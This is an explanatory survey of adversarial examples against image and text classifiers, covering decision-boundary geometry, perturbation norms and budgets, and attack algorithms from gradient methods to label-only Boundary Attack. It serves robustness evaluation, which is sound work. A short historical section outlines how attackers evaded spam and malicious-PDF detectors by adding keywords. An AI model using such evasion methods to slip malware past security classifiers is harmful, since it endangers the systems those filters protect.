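# Minimal adversarial perturbations and decision boundaries in image and text classifiers

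## Decision boundaries and the distance to them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". A text classifier might label emails as spam or legitimate, or film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, functions with a very large number of adjustable weights that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. These networks can be highly accurate on ordinary inputs and still give a wrong answer after a tiny, carefully chosen change. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the classifier mislabels it, while the correct label stays the same. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the image network Inception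 v3 mislabel photographs by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change that no viewer could detect.

The size of the smallest change that makes a classifier mislabel an input is the distance from that input to the edge of the region where the classifier gives the right label.

### Logits and the boundary

For an input x, a network with C classes computes C raw scores, f₁(x) to f_C(x), called logits. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Networks usually apply the softmax function to the logits, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people read as probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it never changes the prediction.

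A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one per label, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, write this as f_i(x) = f_j(x) = max_k f_k(x) for two different classes i and j. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, use predicted labels instead of logits and define the boundary as the set of points that have inputs with different predictions arbitrarily close to them. For the networks used in practice, the two definitions give almost the same set, typically a surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it.

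The gap between the top two logits does not by itself determine the distance to the decision boundary, because multiplying every logit by ten makes the gap ten times larger without moving the boundary.

### Four measures of size and the usual budgets

A perturbation, written δ, is the list of changes to an input, one number per input value. Four measures of its size, called norms, are in common use:

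- ℓ0 is the number of values changed. (Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels, so that three altered colour values in one pixel count once.)
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

For example, adding 0.1 to 100 of the 3,072 values gives a perturbation of size 100 in ℓ0, 10 in ℓ1, 1 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞.

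Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1, so one level is 1/255, or about 0.004. A robustness test sets a budget ε, the largest perturbation it allows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, fixed the budgets that most work uses. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, the budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the budget is 4/255 in ℓ∞. *VanillaBench* (2026) still uses both CIFAR-10 budgets.

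On the 0–255 scale, a budget of 8/255 allows each colour value to rise or fall by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The ImageNet budget allows 4 levels. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 corresponds to a length of 127.5 levels, which allows, for example, one colour value to change by half its range or all 3,072 to change by about 2.3 levels each. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8 levels has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, so scores under the two budgets are not interchangeable.

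Croce and colleagues took these thresholds from earlier work, assuming that every image within the budget should keep its true label. That assumption is about human judgement, and Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these norms perfectly measures what people see as similar. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a stricter argument that does not depend on perception. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not treat two inputs differently when they differ by less than that. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are four and eight times as large, so this argument does not cover them.

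### The minimal perturbation

For an input x with correct label y, the minimal adversarial perturbation δ* solves a constrained problem, here in the form that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to argmax_c f_c(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of δ in the chosen norm and d is the number of input values. Any wrong prediction satisfies the first condition, and the second keeps every pixel value within its legal range. If the classifier already mislabels x, the solution is δ = 0. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead requires only that the predicted label change, so even a mislabelled image has a positive distance.

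The point x + δ* lies on the decision boundary. The top two scores tie there, so changing the prediction takes a slightly larger perturbation, but the difference is negligible. In ℓ2, δ* also meets the boundary at a right angle, provided the boundary is smooth there and the pixel limits do not interfere. If it met the boundary at a slant, another point on the boundary would be closer to x. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used these properties to check perturbations from the DeepFool algorithm on a CIFAR-10 network. Shrinking a truly minimal perturbation even slightly should restore the original label. The success rate of DeepFool's perturbations fell sharply only when they were shrunk to around 90% of their original size, so the algorithm had overshot.

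No formula gives δ* for deep networks, so researchers bound its size from above and below. A search that finds a mislabelled input gives an upper bound, because the minimum distance cannot be larger than the distance to that input. A better search can only lower this bound. A failed search gives no bound, because it may have missed a mislabelled input nearby. A lower bound requires a proof that no point within some radius is mislabelled. The radius for which such a proof succeeds is called the certified radius.

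*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes a simple way to prove a minimum distance to the boundary. If a perturbation can move the vector of logits by at most L times the perturbation's length, the gap between any two logits can shrink by at most √2·L per unit of length. An input whose top two logits differ by g therefore lies at least g/(√2·L) from the boundary. But L may be huge. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, Szegedy and colleagues bounded each of eight layers separately, with values from 2.75 to 11. The product of these bounds, leaving aside normalisation layers, is about 790,000, so a logit gap of 10 would guarantee a distance of only 0.000009. The guarantee is sound but close to useless, and Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a large L does not show that adversarial examples exist.

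Robustness across a whole set of test images can be bounded from above and below in the same way. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under every perturbation tried within the budget. It tends to be too high because the search may miss some harmful perturbations. Certified accuracy, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines as the share of inputs for which a verifier proves robustness within the budget, tends to be too low, so the true figure lies between the two.

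Knowing the distance for each input makes it unnecessary to choose a budget. The robustness–perturbation curve plots, for every ε, the share of inputs whose distance is greater than ε. For five images with ℓ2 distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, the curve starts at 80%, the ordinary accuracy, because the classifier already gets one image wrong. The curve is at 40% for a budget of 0.5 and reaches zero at 1.1. A curve based on distances found by searches can only lie on or above the true curve. Scionis and colleagues stress that the curves of two models may cross, in which case which model is more robust depends on the budget.

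### The distance to a linear boundary

Linear classifiers allow an exact formula for the distance to the boundary. With two classes, a linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input value and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the class, so the boundary is the flat surface where w·x + b = 0. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so it reaches the boundary when w·δ = −(w·x + b).

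In ℓ2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a perturbation δ can change the score: |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂. The distance to the boundary is therefore |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it points along w or −w, whichever moves the score toward zero. In ℓ∞, a perturbation that moves each value by at most t changes the score by at most t‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The distance is then |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁, and a perturbation of that size reaches the boundary by moving every value by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its weight.

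Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-sized images has 3,072 inputs, every weight is +1 or −1, some image scores 30, and pixel values have no limits. The absolute weights add up to 3,072, and the length of w is √3,072, about 55.4.

| Measure | Distance to a linear boundary | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | score ÷ sum of absolute weights | about 0.0098, or 2.5/255 |
| ℓ2 | score ÷ length of w | about 0.54 |
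| ℓ1 | score ÷ largest absolute weight | 30 |
| ℓ0 | one value, if it may move without limit | 1 |

Changing each colour value by 2.5 levels is enough to flip the prediction. That is less than a third of the usual ℓ∞ budget, but the minimum ℓ2 distance, 0.54, is just over the usual ℓ2 budget. The image would therefore count as robust in the ℓ2 test but not in the ℓ∞ test, even though a single perturbation attains both minimum distances. The ℓ0 entry holds only without the pixel limits. If each colour value can move by at most 1, at least 30 values have to change.

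A random change of length 1 has a much smaller effect, typically moving the score by about 1 (the length of w divided by √3,072), and is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Moving the score by 30 this way would take a change of length around 30, about 55 times the minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues based an explanation of adversarial examples on this kind of arithmetic.

With more than two classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply the formula to the difference between the predicted class's logit and each other class's logit, and take the smallest result. The formula also partly applies to deep networks. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that a network built from common piecewise-linear parts divides the input space into many flat-sided cells and is exactly linear, up to a constant, inside each one. The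 linear distance is reliable when the nearest part of the boundary lies in the same cell as the input. Otherwise, it is an estimate, which gradient searches refine step by step.

### How the phenomenon came to light

By 2004, researchers had shown that spammers could get past a linear spam filter by adding words typical of legitimate mail. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended this evasion to nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Their method follows the gradient, which shows how the classifier's score responds to a small change in each input value. They also altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier read it as a 7, though it looked only slightly like one.

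Biggio and colleagues mainly tested their attack on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. The classifiers counted keywords in a file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear classifier. Neural networks at first looked much harder to evade, but this was because the gradient search stalled in wide regions where their scores were nearly flat. Adding a term that steered the search towards known legitimate files made evasion much more successful. The team looked for the most confident error within a fixed distance rather than the smallest change, because a defender can shift the threshold slightly to catch a file that barely crosses the boundary.

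Szegedy and colleagues, also in 2013, posed the problem for deep image networks as a search for the smallest ℓ2 change, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet labelled one set of altered photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, less than two levels out of 255. On a small network for handwritten digits, perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise about five times as large caused an error rate of only 5%.

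A network trained on separate images also misclassified some of the altered digits, with an error rate of 5.9%. Enlarging the perturbations to 0.1 raised that rate to 43%, while random noise of the same size produced an error rate of only 2.7%. A quirk of one training run is therefore unlikely to explain the errors.

### What replaces distance in text

A word is either present or absent, so text has no equivalent of a change of 2.5/255, and practically no real sentence sits exactly on the boundary. The boundary runs between neighbouring texts that receive different labels. A perturbation is a set of edits, and the simplest measures of its size count the characters inserted, deleted or replaced, or the words swapped. Biggio and colleagues already proposed such a limit for spam, a maximum number of words that the sender may alter without losing the message's meaning.

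Even a single edit can change a text's correct label. Changing "the film was good" to "the film was bad" swaps one word and reverses the label, so a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake. Misspelling "terrible" as "terrib1e" is also a single edit, but it leaves the meaning intact for human readers. Text studies therefore also need to check that the meaning survives, using an automatic similarity score or human judges. In image studies, the perturbation budget is chosen to be small enough that the label should not change.

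### What the searcher can see

White-box access means the searcher can read the model's weights and compute gradients. With label-only access, the searcher submits inputs and sees only the predicted label for each. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) describes an intermediate case in which the model also returns its scores. The minimal distance is the same in every case because it depends only on the model and the input. Access affects how close a search can get to that distance and how many queries, or uses of the model, it needs. Searches can often work well with limited access. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute classifier on 100 files labelled by their target, searched against the substitute, and evaded the target only slightly less often than with full knowledge.

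### Training against perturbations

Adversarial training is the most direct response: perturb the training inputs so as to raise the model's error, then train the model on the results. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version with a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues made the idea cheap by computing each perturbation in a single gradient step, and the error rate of a digit classifier on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

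min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part looks for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss L, a measure of the model's error. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average of this worst-case loss. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box search they ran. If training could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough loss would guarantee that there were no harmful perturbations within the budget. In practice a gradient search solves it approximately, so a good result shows only that this search, and others no stronger, fail to find a harmful perturbation. *VanillaBench* found that adversarially trained networks were substantially less accurate on unperturbed inputs than ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture.

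## Gradient search for the smallest change to an image

Adversarial training contains a search of its own, for the perturbation within a fixed budget that raises the loss most:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The search for the smallest change swaps the objective and the constraint. It minimises ‖δ‖ while requiring a wrong prediction, argmax_c f_c(x + δ) ≠ y. Researchers with white-box access use gradients for both problems.

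*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) explains that the fixed-budget problem is easier than finding the smallest perturbation. Both of its constraints concern δ alone, so if a step takes δ outside the budget, the search can move it back to the nearest allowed value. A constraint on the network's prediction has no such simple correction. But searching for the smallest perturbation yields the whole robustness–perturbation curve, whereas a fixed-budget search must be rerun for each ε.

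### Raising the loss within a budget

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The method moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, then clips the result to the valid range. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the standard example, in which a step of ε = 0.007 changes a network's label for a photograph from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

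This step would be the best possible one in ℓ∞ if the loss were linear across the whole budget. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so a long step can fail to produce the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest ε at which one step would produce a randomly chosen wrong label. They found one in 51% of attempts on a CIFAR-10 network and 2% on Inception v3. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets, some images were still classified correctly even when ε was very large.

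Taking many small steps helps a great deal. Projected gradient descent, the search inside Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, repeats the update

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ, y)))

where α is a small step size and Π moves δ back into the budget. In ℓ∞, Π trims each value of δ to between −ε and ε. In ℓ2, the step usually follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and Π shortens δ to length ε if it has become longer. Researchers often run the search several times from random starting points within the budget. An iterated version of the sign method, with steps of 1/256, reached the random target label for every CIFAR-10 image in Carlini and Wagner's test and for 99% of ImageNet images. The average ℓ∞ size was 0.014 on CIFAR-10, half that of the single-step successes.

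### DeepFool: linearise and step

DeepFool applies the distance formula for linear classifiers over and over. At the current point it replaces each logit by its linear approximation, works out which other class has the nearest approximate boundary, and moves straight to that boundary. It then computes new gradients at the new point and repeats until the label changes. For two classes with score f, one step is

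x ← x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

For example, suppose a toy classifier with two inputs, x and y, has the score x² + y² − 1, so its boundary is the circle x² + y² = 1. If the search starts at (2, 0), the nearest boundary point is (1, 0), at a distance of 1.

| Step | Starting point | Score | Slope | Step length | Total perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | (1.25, 0) | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 | 0.975 |
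| 3 | (1.025, 0) | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.0247 | 0.9997 |

Each step falls short because the slope is steeper where the step starts than it is nearer the circle. The error shrinks quickly, from 0.25 to 0.025 to 0.0003, as in Newton's method for solving equations, which is closely related to DeepFool. But the point never crosses the circle, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02, which here gives 1.0197 and puts the point just inside.

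The original test of DeepFool covered networks for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and measured the ℓ2 length of each perturbation as a fraction of the image's length. The average was 0.023 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.0019 for the ImageNet network GoogLeNet. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On the CIFAR-10 network it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, while the method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds to find perturbations of about the same size (0.024).

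The fast gradient sign method took 0.18 seconds, but its perturbations were five times as long as DeepFool's. Part of that gap comes from the norm, since moving every pixel equally does badly in ℓ2. In ℓ∞, its perturbations were three times as large as DeepFool's on the same network.

### Why the endpoint is usually not the nearest point

The circle example makes DeepFool look more accurate than it generally is. Every gradient along the route points at the centre, so all the steps lie on one line, which leads to the nearest point on the circle.

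In the next example, the ellipse x²/9 + y² = 1 replaces the circle, the score is x²/9 + y² − 1, and the search starts from (3, 2). The score there changes much faster vertically than horizontally, so DeepFool's first step goes almost straight down. Later steps bend increasingly to the left. The search ends near (2.64, 0.47), at a distance of 1.568 from the start, but the nearest point of the ellipse is near (2.39, 0.61), at 1.523. Each step takes approximately the shortest route to the ellipse from the current point, without taking the original input into account.

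The shortest perturbation meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, but DeepFool's does not. On the ellipse, it is about 19° off. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine between DeepFool's perturbation and the gradient at its endpoint, which would be 1 if the perturbation met the boundary at a right angle. The average was only 0.14 on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but 0.89 on LeNet, a much smaller network.

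Their 2023 revision, SuperDeepFool, uses the right angle to correct the search. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, at some point x̃, and computes the direction w perpendicular to the boundary there (the difference between the gradients of the two competing logits). It then keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along w:

x ← x₀ + [(x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖²] w

Here x₀ is the original image. If x̃ lies on the boundary, the new x is the point closest to x₀ on the flat surface tangent to the boundary at x̃. DeepFool then resumes from x. On the ellipse, this correction moves the search to about (2.22, 0.74), and the next DeepFool steps reach the boundary at a distance of 1.544. Two more rounds reduce the distance to 1.529 and then 1.525, close to the true minimum of 1.523.

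On a small CIFAR-10 network, the revision reduced the median ℓ2 distance from 0.15 to 0.10 but increased the number of gradient computations per image from 14 to 32. Correcting three times after each DeepFool step reduced the distance only to 0.14, perhaps because the extra corrections undid progress towards the boundary. On ResNet-18, the average cosine rose from 0.14 to 0.72. A shortest perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, but a perturbation that does so is not always the shortest. For example, the line from (3, 2) to the farthest point of the ellipse also meets the ellipse at a right angle. SuperDeepFool's distances are therefore still upper bounds on the minimum distance.

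Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, had already dealt with the drift in another way. Their search, known as FAB, linearises the boundary at the current point, as DeepFool does, but projects two points onto the resulting flat surface: the current point and the original image. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections. The weight on the original's projection is

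α = d_current / (d_current + d_original), up to a fixed maximum

where the two d's are the distances from the current point and from the original to the flat surface. When the current point is already close to the boundary, the linear approximation is most reliable near it, so the pull towards the original is weak.

FAB steps slightly past the surface to make sure it crosses. After each success, it moves the point 10% of the way back to the original and continues from there, following the boundary towards closer points. A short interpolation along the line to the original removes any remaining overshoot. The projections stay exactly within the pixel limits, whereas DeepFool applies the limits only by clipping after each step. The search has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant does not affect it. On an adversarially trained digit network, adding even a weak pull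 towards the original (α no greater than 0.1) to DeepFool's step made the search stronger.

### Penalising size

Szegedy and colleagues had turned the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by adding the size of the perturbation to the network's loss. Carlini and Wagner kept this idea but replaced the loss. For a search that accepts any wrong label, they minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(f_y(x + δ) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x + δ), 0)

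The second term is the margin by which the correct logit exceeds the highest other logit, and it falls to zero once another logit matches the correct one. The constant c sets the weight of this term relative to the size of the perturbation. If c is too small, the search stays near the original image and never crosses the decision boundary, but if c is too large, the search ends up further from the image than necessary. The best value varies widely between images, and Rony and colleagues found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on handwritten digits. The search is therefore repeated many times for each image, using binary search to find the smallest c that works.

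Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the second term, and the average distance differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, performed worst. A trained network is so confident about an ordinary image that the gradient of this loss almost vanishes there. They measured it at about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so a single c can work for the whole search if the second term uses logits.

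The method writes each pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w, which keeps every pixel within its limits and avoids the flat spots that clipping can create. In the ℓ∞ version, a penalty on only the largest change ignores all the others, so the search swings back and forth between two nearly equal values. To prevent this, Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by 10% after each success.

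They tested the method on a digit classifier, a CIFAR-10 network with 80% accuracy and Inception v3, and it found an adversarial example every time. On CIFAR-10 the mean ℓ2 distance was 0.17 for the wrong label that was easiest to reach, 0.33 for a random wrong label and 0.51 for the hardest. Their version of DeepFool, which accepts whichever wrong label it reaches, averaged 0.85. The method also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training scheme that had stopped earlier searches by making their gradients vanish.

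Rony and colleagues only partly reproduced the large lead over DeepFool. When they ran both methods on a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, the means were 0.154 for Carlini and Wagner's method and 0.180 for DeepFool. On Inception v3, DeepFool had the lower mean, 0.38 against 0.47, although it failed on 1.5% of images. Their different implementation of DeepFool may account for some of the change. The gap also depends on the type of network. On a wide 28-layer CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's mean was 0.51, nearly four times Carlini and Wagner's 0.13.

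Such a gap can change whether a network appears robust. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the 28-layer network would have a robust accuracy of 38.3% judged by DeepFool's distances, but only 0.2% judged by Carlini and Wagner's.

### Adjusting the radius

The price of the penalty method is time. In Rony and colleagues' test it needed about 36,000 gradient computations per CIFAR-10 image and over 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet images. Their alternative, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no weight c to find. It keeps the perturbation at a set length, or radius, and treats the search for a good direction as a fixed-budget problem whose budget keeps changing:

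1. Compute the gradient of the loss and take a step of set length along it.
2. If the point before the step was mislabelled, multiply the radius by 0.95. Otherwise multiply it by 1.05.
3. Rescale the perturbation to the new radius, clip the pixels to their limits and round them to whole levels.

The radius starts at 1, and the steps become shorter during the search. Once the search has found the right direction, the radius hovers around the boundary. One success and one failure together multiply it by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so it slowly shrinks. Shrinking by 5% per iteration, the radius can fall from 1 to about 0.006 in 100 iterations. That is roughly the size of a one-level change to a single value, the smallest change an image file can hold.

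With 100 gradients per image, DDN reached a mean distance of 0.150 on CIFAR-10, slightly smaller than the 0.154 from Carlini and Wagner's method with 36,000 gradients. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took under ten minutes and its mean distance was again smaller (0.38 against 0.47). On digits, its distances were about 4% larger than Carlini and Wagner's. DDN was fast enough to use in adversarial training, and a CIFAR-10 network trained with it kept 67.6% accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5, compared with 56.1% for Mądry and colleagues' network. This comparison favours DDN because the Mądry network was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

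DDN works only in ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with a search known as FMN. To reach the boundary quickly, FMN sets the radius with the linear distance formula until it finds a first mislabelled point. It then shrinks the radius after each success and expands it after each failure, by percentages that decline over the run so that the radius oscillates less and less. FMN also uses the difference between logits instead of cross-entropy, and it lets the perturbation be shorter than the radius, whereas DDN always stretches the perturbation to full length.

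In tests on seven networks for digits and CIFAR-10, most of them trained to be robust, FMN improved most clearly on other attacks in ℓ1. Its median distance on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 3.04, compared with 4.79 for FAB. In ℓ2 and ℓ∞, FMN did about as well as the best other attacks. It often came within 10% of its final distance after 10 to 30 queries. On CIFAR-10, each FAB query took around three times as long as an FMN query because FAB needs a gradient for every class.

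Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with projected gradient descent at fixed budgets, the task projected gradient descent is designed for. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, FMN made an ImageNet ResNet-18 mislabel 65.8% of images, compared with 61.7% for projected gradient descent. Across three norms and two networks, FMN had the higher success rate in five comparisons and tied in one. At least on these ordinary networks, searching for the smallest change does not reduce the success rate at a given budget.

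### Distances on the same networks

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran all of these ℓ2 searches on the same networks. The table gives the median distance, with the number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Search | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
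| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

Perturbations smaller than a fifth of the usual ℓ2 budget make the ordinary CIFAR-10 network mislabel half its images. On ImageNet, adversarial training makes the median distance about nine times as long. FAB, FMN and SuperDeepFool work differently but find nearly the same distances. This suggests that much smaller perturbations don't exist for these networks, although all three methods follow gradients and could miss the same nearby points.

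The methods no longer give similar results on a digit network trained for provable robustness. The median perturbation was 1.37 for SuperDeepFool, 3.34 for FAB and 5.31 for DeepFool, while Carlini and Wagner's method failed on more than 95% of images. ALMA, a search based on Lagrange multipliers, had the smallest median, 1.26, but it computed 1,000 gradients per image, compared with 52 for SuperDeepFool.

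Small differences in such rankings also depend on tuning. When Pintor and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each image, the median ℓ2 perturbation sizes on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network ranged from 0.61 for FMN to 0.67 for Carlini–Wagner. With one setting for all images, DDN had the lowest median, 0.66, while FMN's was 0.67 and Carlini–Wagner's was 0.86. A sound evaluation involves running several searches and keeping the smallest perturbation found for each image.

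Many of these perturbations are too small to store in an ordinary image file. A typical ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.09, spread evenly over them, changes each value by only 6% of one level, which rounding would erase. These distances therefore describe the network as a function of real numbers. Carlini and Wagner round their results to whole levels and, if rounding breaks the attack, adjust one pixel value at a time until it works again. DDN rounds at every step. Distances from these two methods therefore apply to images that can be saved, and may be longer for that reason.

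### Changing as few values as possible

Gradients do not help minimize a count such as ℓ0, the number of changed values. Changing an already altered value slightly more or less does not change the count, so the gradient is zero except where a value first changes and the count jumps. Finding the exact smallest set of values to change is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

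An early method chose which pixels to change greedily. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, computed how each output of the network responds to each pixel and combined the results into a "saliency map". In the version Carlini and Wagner describe, the method scores pairs of pixels. For each pair, A is its total effect on the target class's logit and B is its total effect on all the other logits. Among pairs with A above zero and B below zero, the method picks the one with the largest −A·B, changes those two pixels, and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit.

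Papernot and colleagues' method could make a small digit-recognition network assign any chosen label to a digit 97% of the time. It changed 4% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784, and took less than a second. The method does not scale to ImageNet, because comparing all pairs of pixels there takes about 2³⁶ operations per step.

Carlini and Wagner instead started by allowing every pixel to change. They ran their ℓ2 search, froze the pixel that contributed least to the result, and repeated this until the search failed. For random target labels on CIFAR-10, they needed to change 13 pixels on average, compared with 58 for the saliency map method. On Inception v3, changing 48 pixels was enough to produce some wrong label. Sparse attacks change each pixel by a large amount, and most of the changes to digit images were visible.

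Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, made the count itself smooth. They replace ‖δ‖₀ with

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

An unchanged value adds 0 to the sum, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91 and a change of 0.3 adds 0.99. The sum is therefore close to the number of changed values when changes are either zero or large, and it has a useful gradient in between. σ-zero minimises this sum, divided by the number of input values, plus a term for the logit margin. That term includes an extra 1 while the classifier still predicts the correct label, so σ-zero does not need a tuned weight like c.

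The smooth count alone leaves tiny changes on every value, so after each step σ-zero sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises while the image is mislabelled, which removes more of the small changes, and falls when the classifier labels the image correctly again.

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on 18 networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18, σ-zero changed the label by altering a median of 5 colour values, compared with 12 for FMN. The next-best method, which starts from an already mislabelled image and follows the boundary inwards, needed 7 values and took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist ℓ1 perturbations, the median rose to 32 values for σ-zero, 34 for the boundary-following search and 52 for FMN. σ-zero also outperformed searches designed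 for a fixed number of changes in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was another ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network, where changing 50 values with a sparse form of projected gradient descent made the network mislabel 84.6% of images, compared with 82.7% for σ-zero.

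## Search when only the predicted label is visible

All the searches so far compute gradients from the model's weights. With label-only access, most inputs give no gradient to follow, because small changes to an input change the predicted label only near the decision boundary. Label-only searches therefore first find the boundary and then stay close to it.

Finding one boundary point is easy. The searcher needs any input that the classifier mislabels, however little it resembles the original. Random noise will usually do, and a search for a particular wrong label can start from a photograph of that class. Somewhere on the straight line from this input to the original, the label becomes correct. Binary search queries the midpoint, keeps the half that still has a wrong label at one end and the right label at the other, and repeats. Ten queries locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the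 line's length. (Two sentences have no midpoint, so label-only searches in text work differently.)

A boundary point found this way is usually far from the original. For the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs described earlier, a random change had to be about 55 times the minimum length to reach the boundary. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) notes that searching along random lines gives perturbations orders of magnitude larger than gradient searches do. The rest of the search therefore tries to find a direction in which the boundary is closer.

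### A random walk along the boundary

Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective search of this kind for deep networks and natural photographs. It starts from an input that the classifier mislabels and repeats three steps:

1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
2. Move slightly closer to the original.
3. Keep the new point if the classifier still mislabels it. Otherwise go back.

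The search adjusts the lengths of both its sideways steps and its steps towards the original. If the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the sideways steps, about half of them should stay in the wrong-label region. When far fewer do, the search shortens them. It ends when even tiny steps towards the original leave that region.

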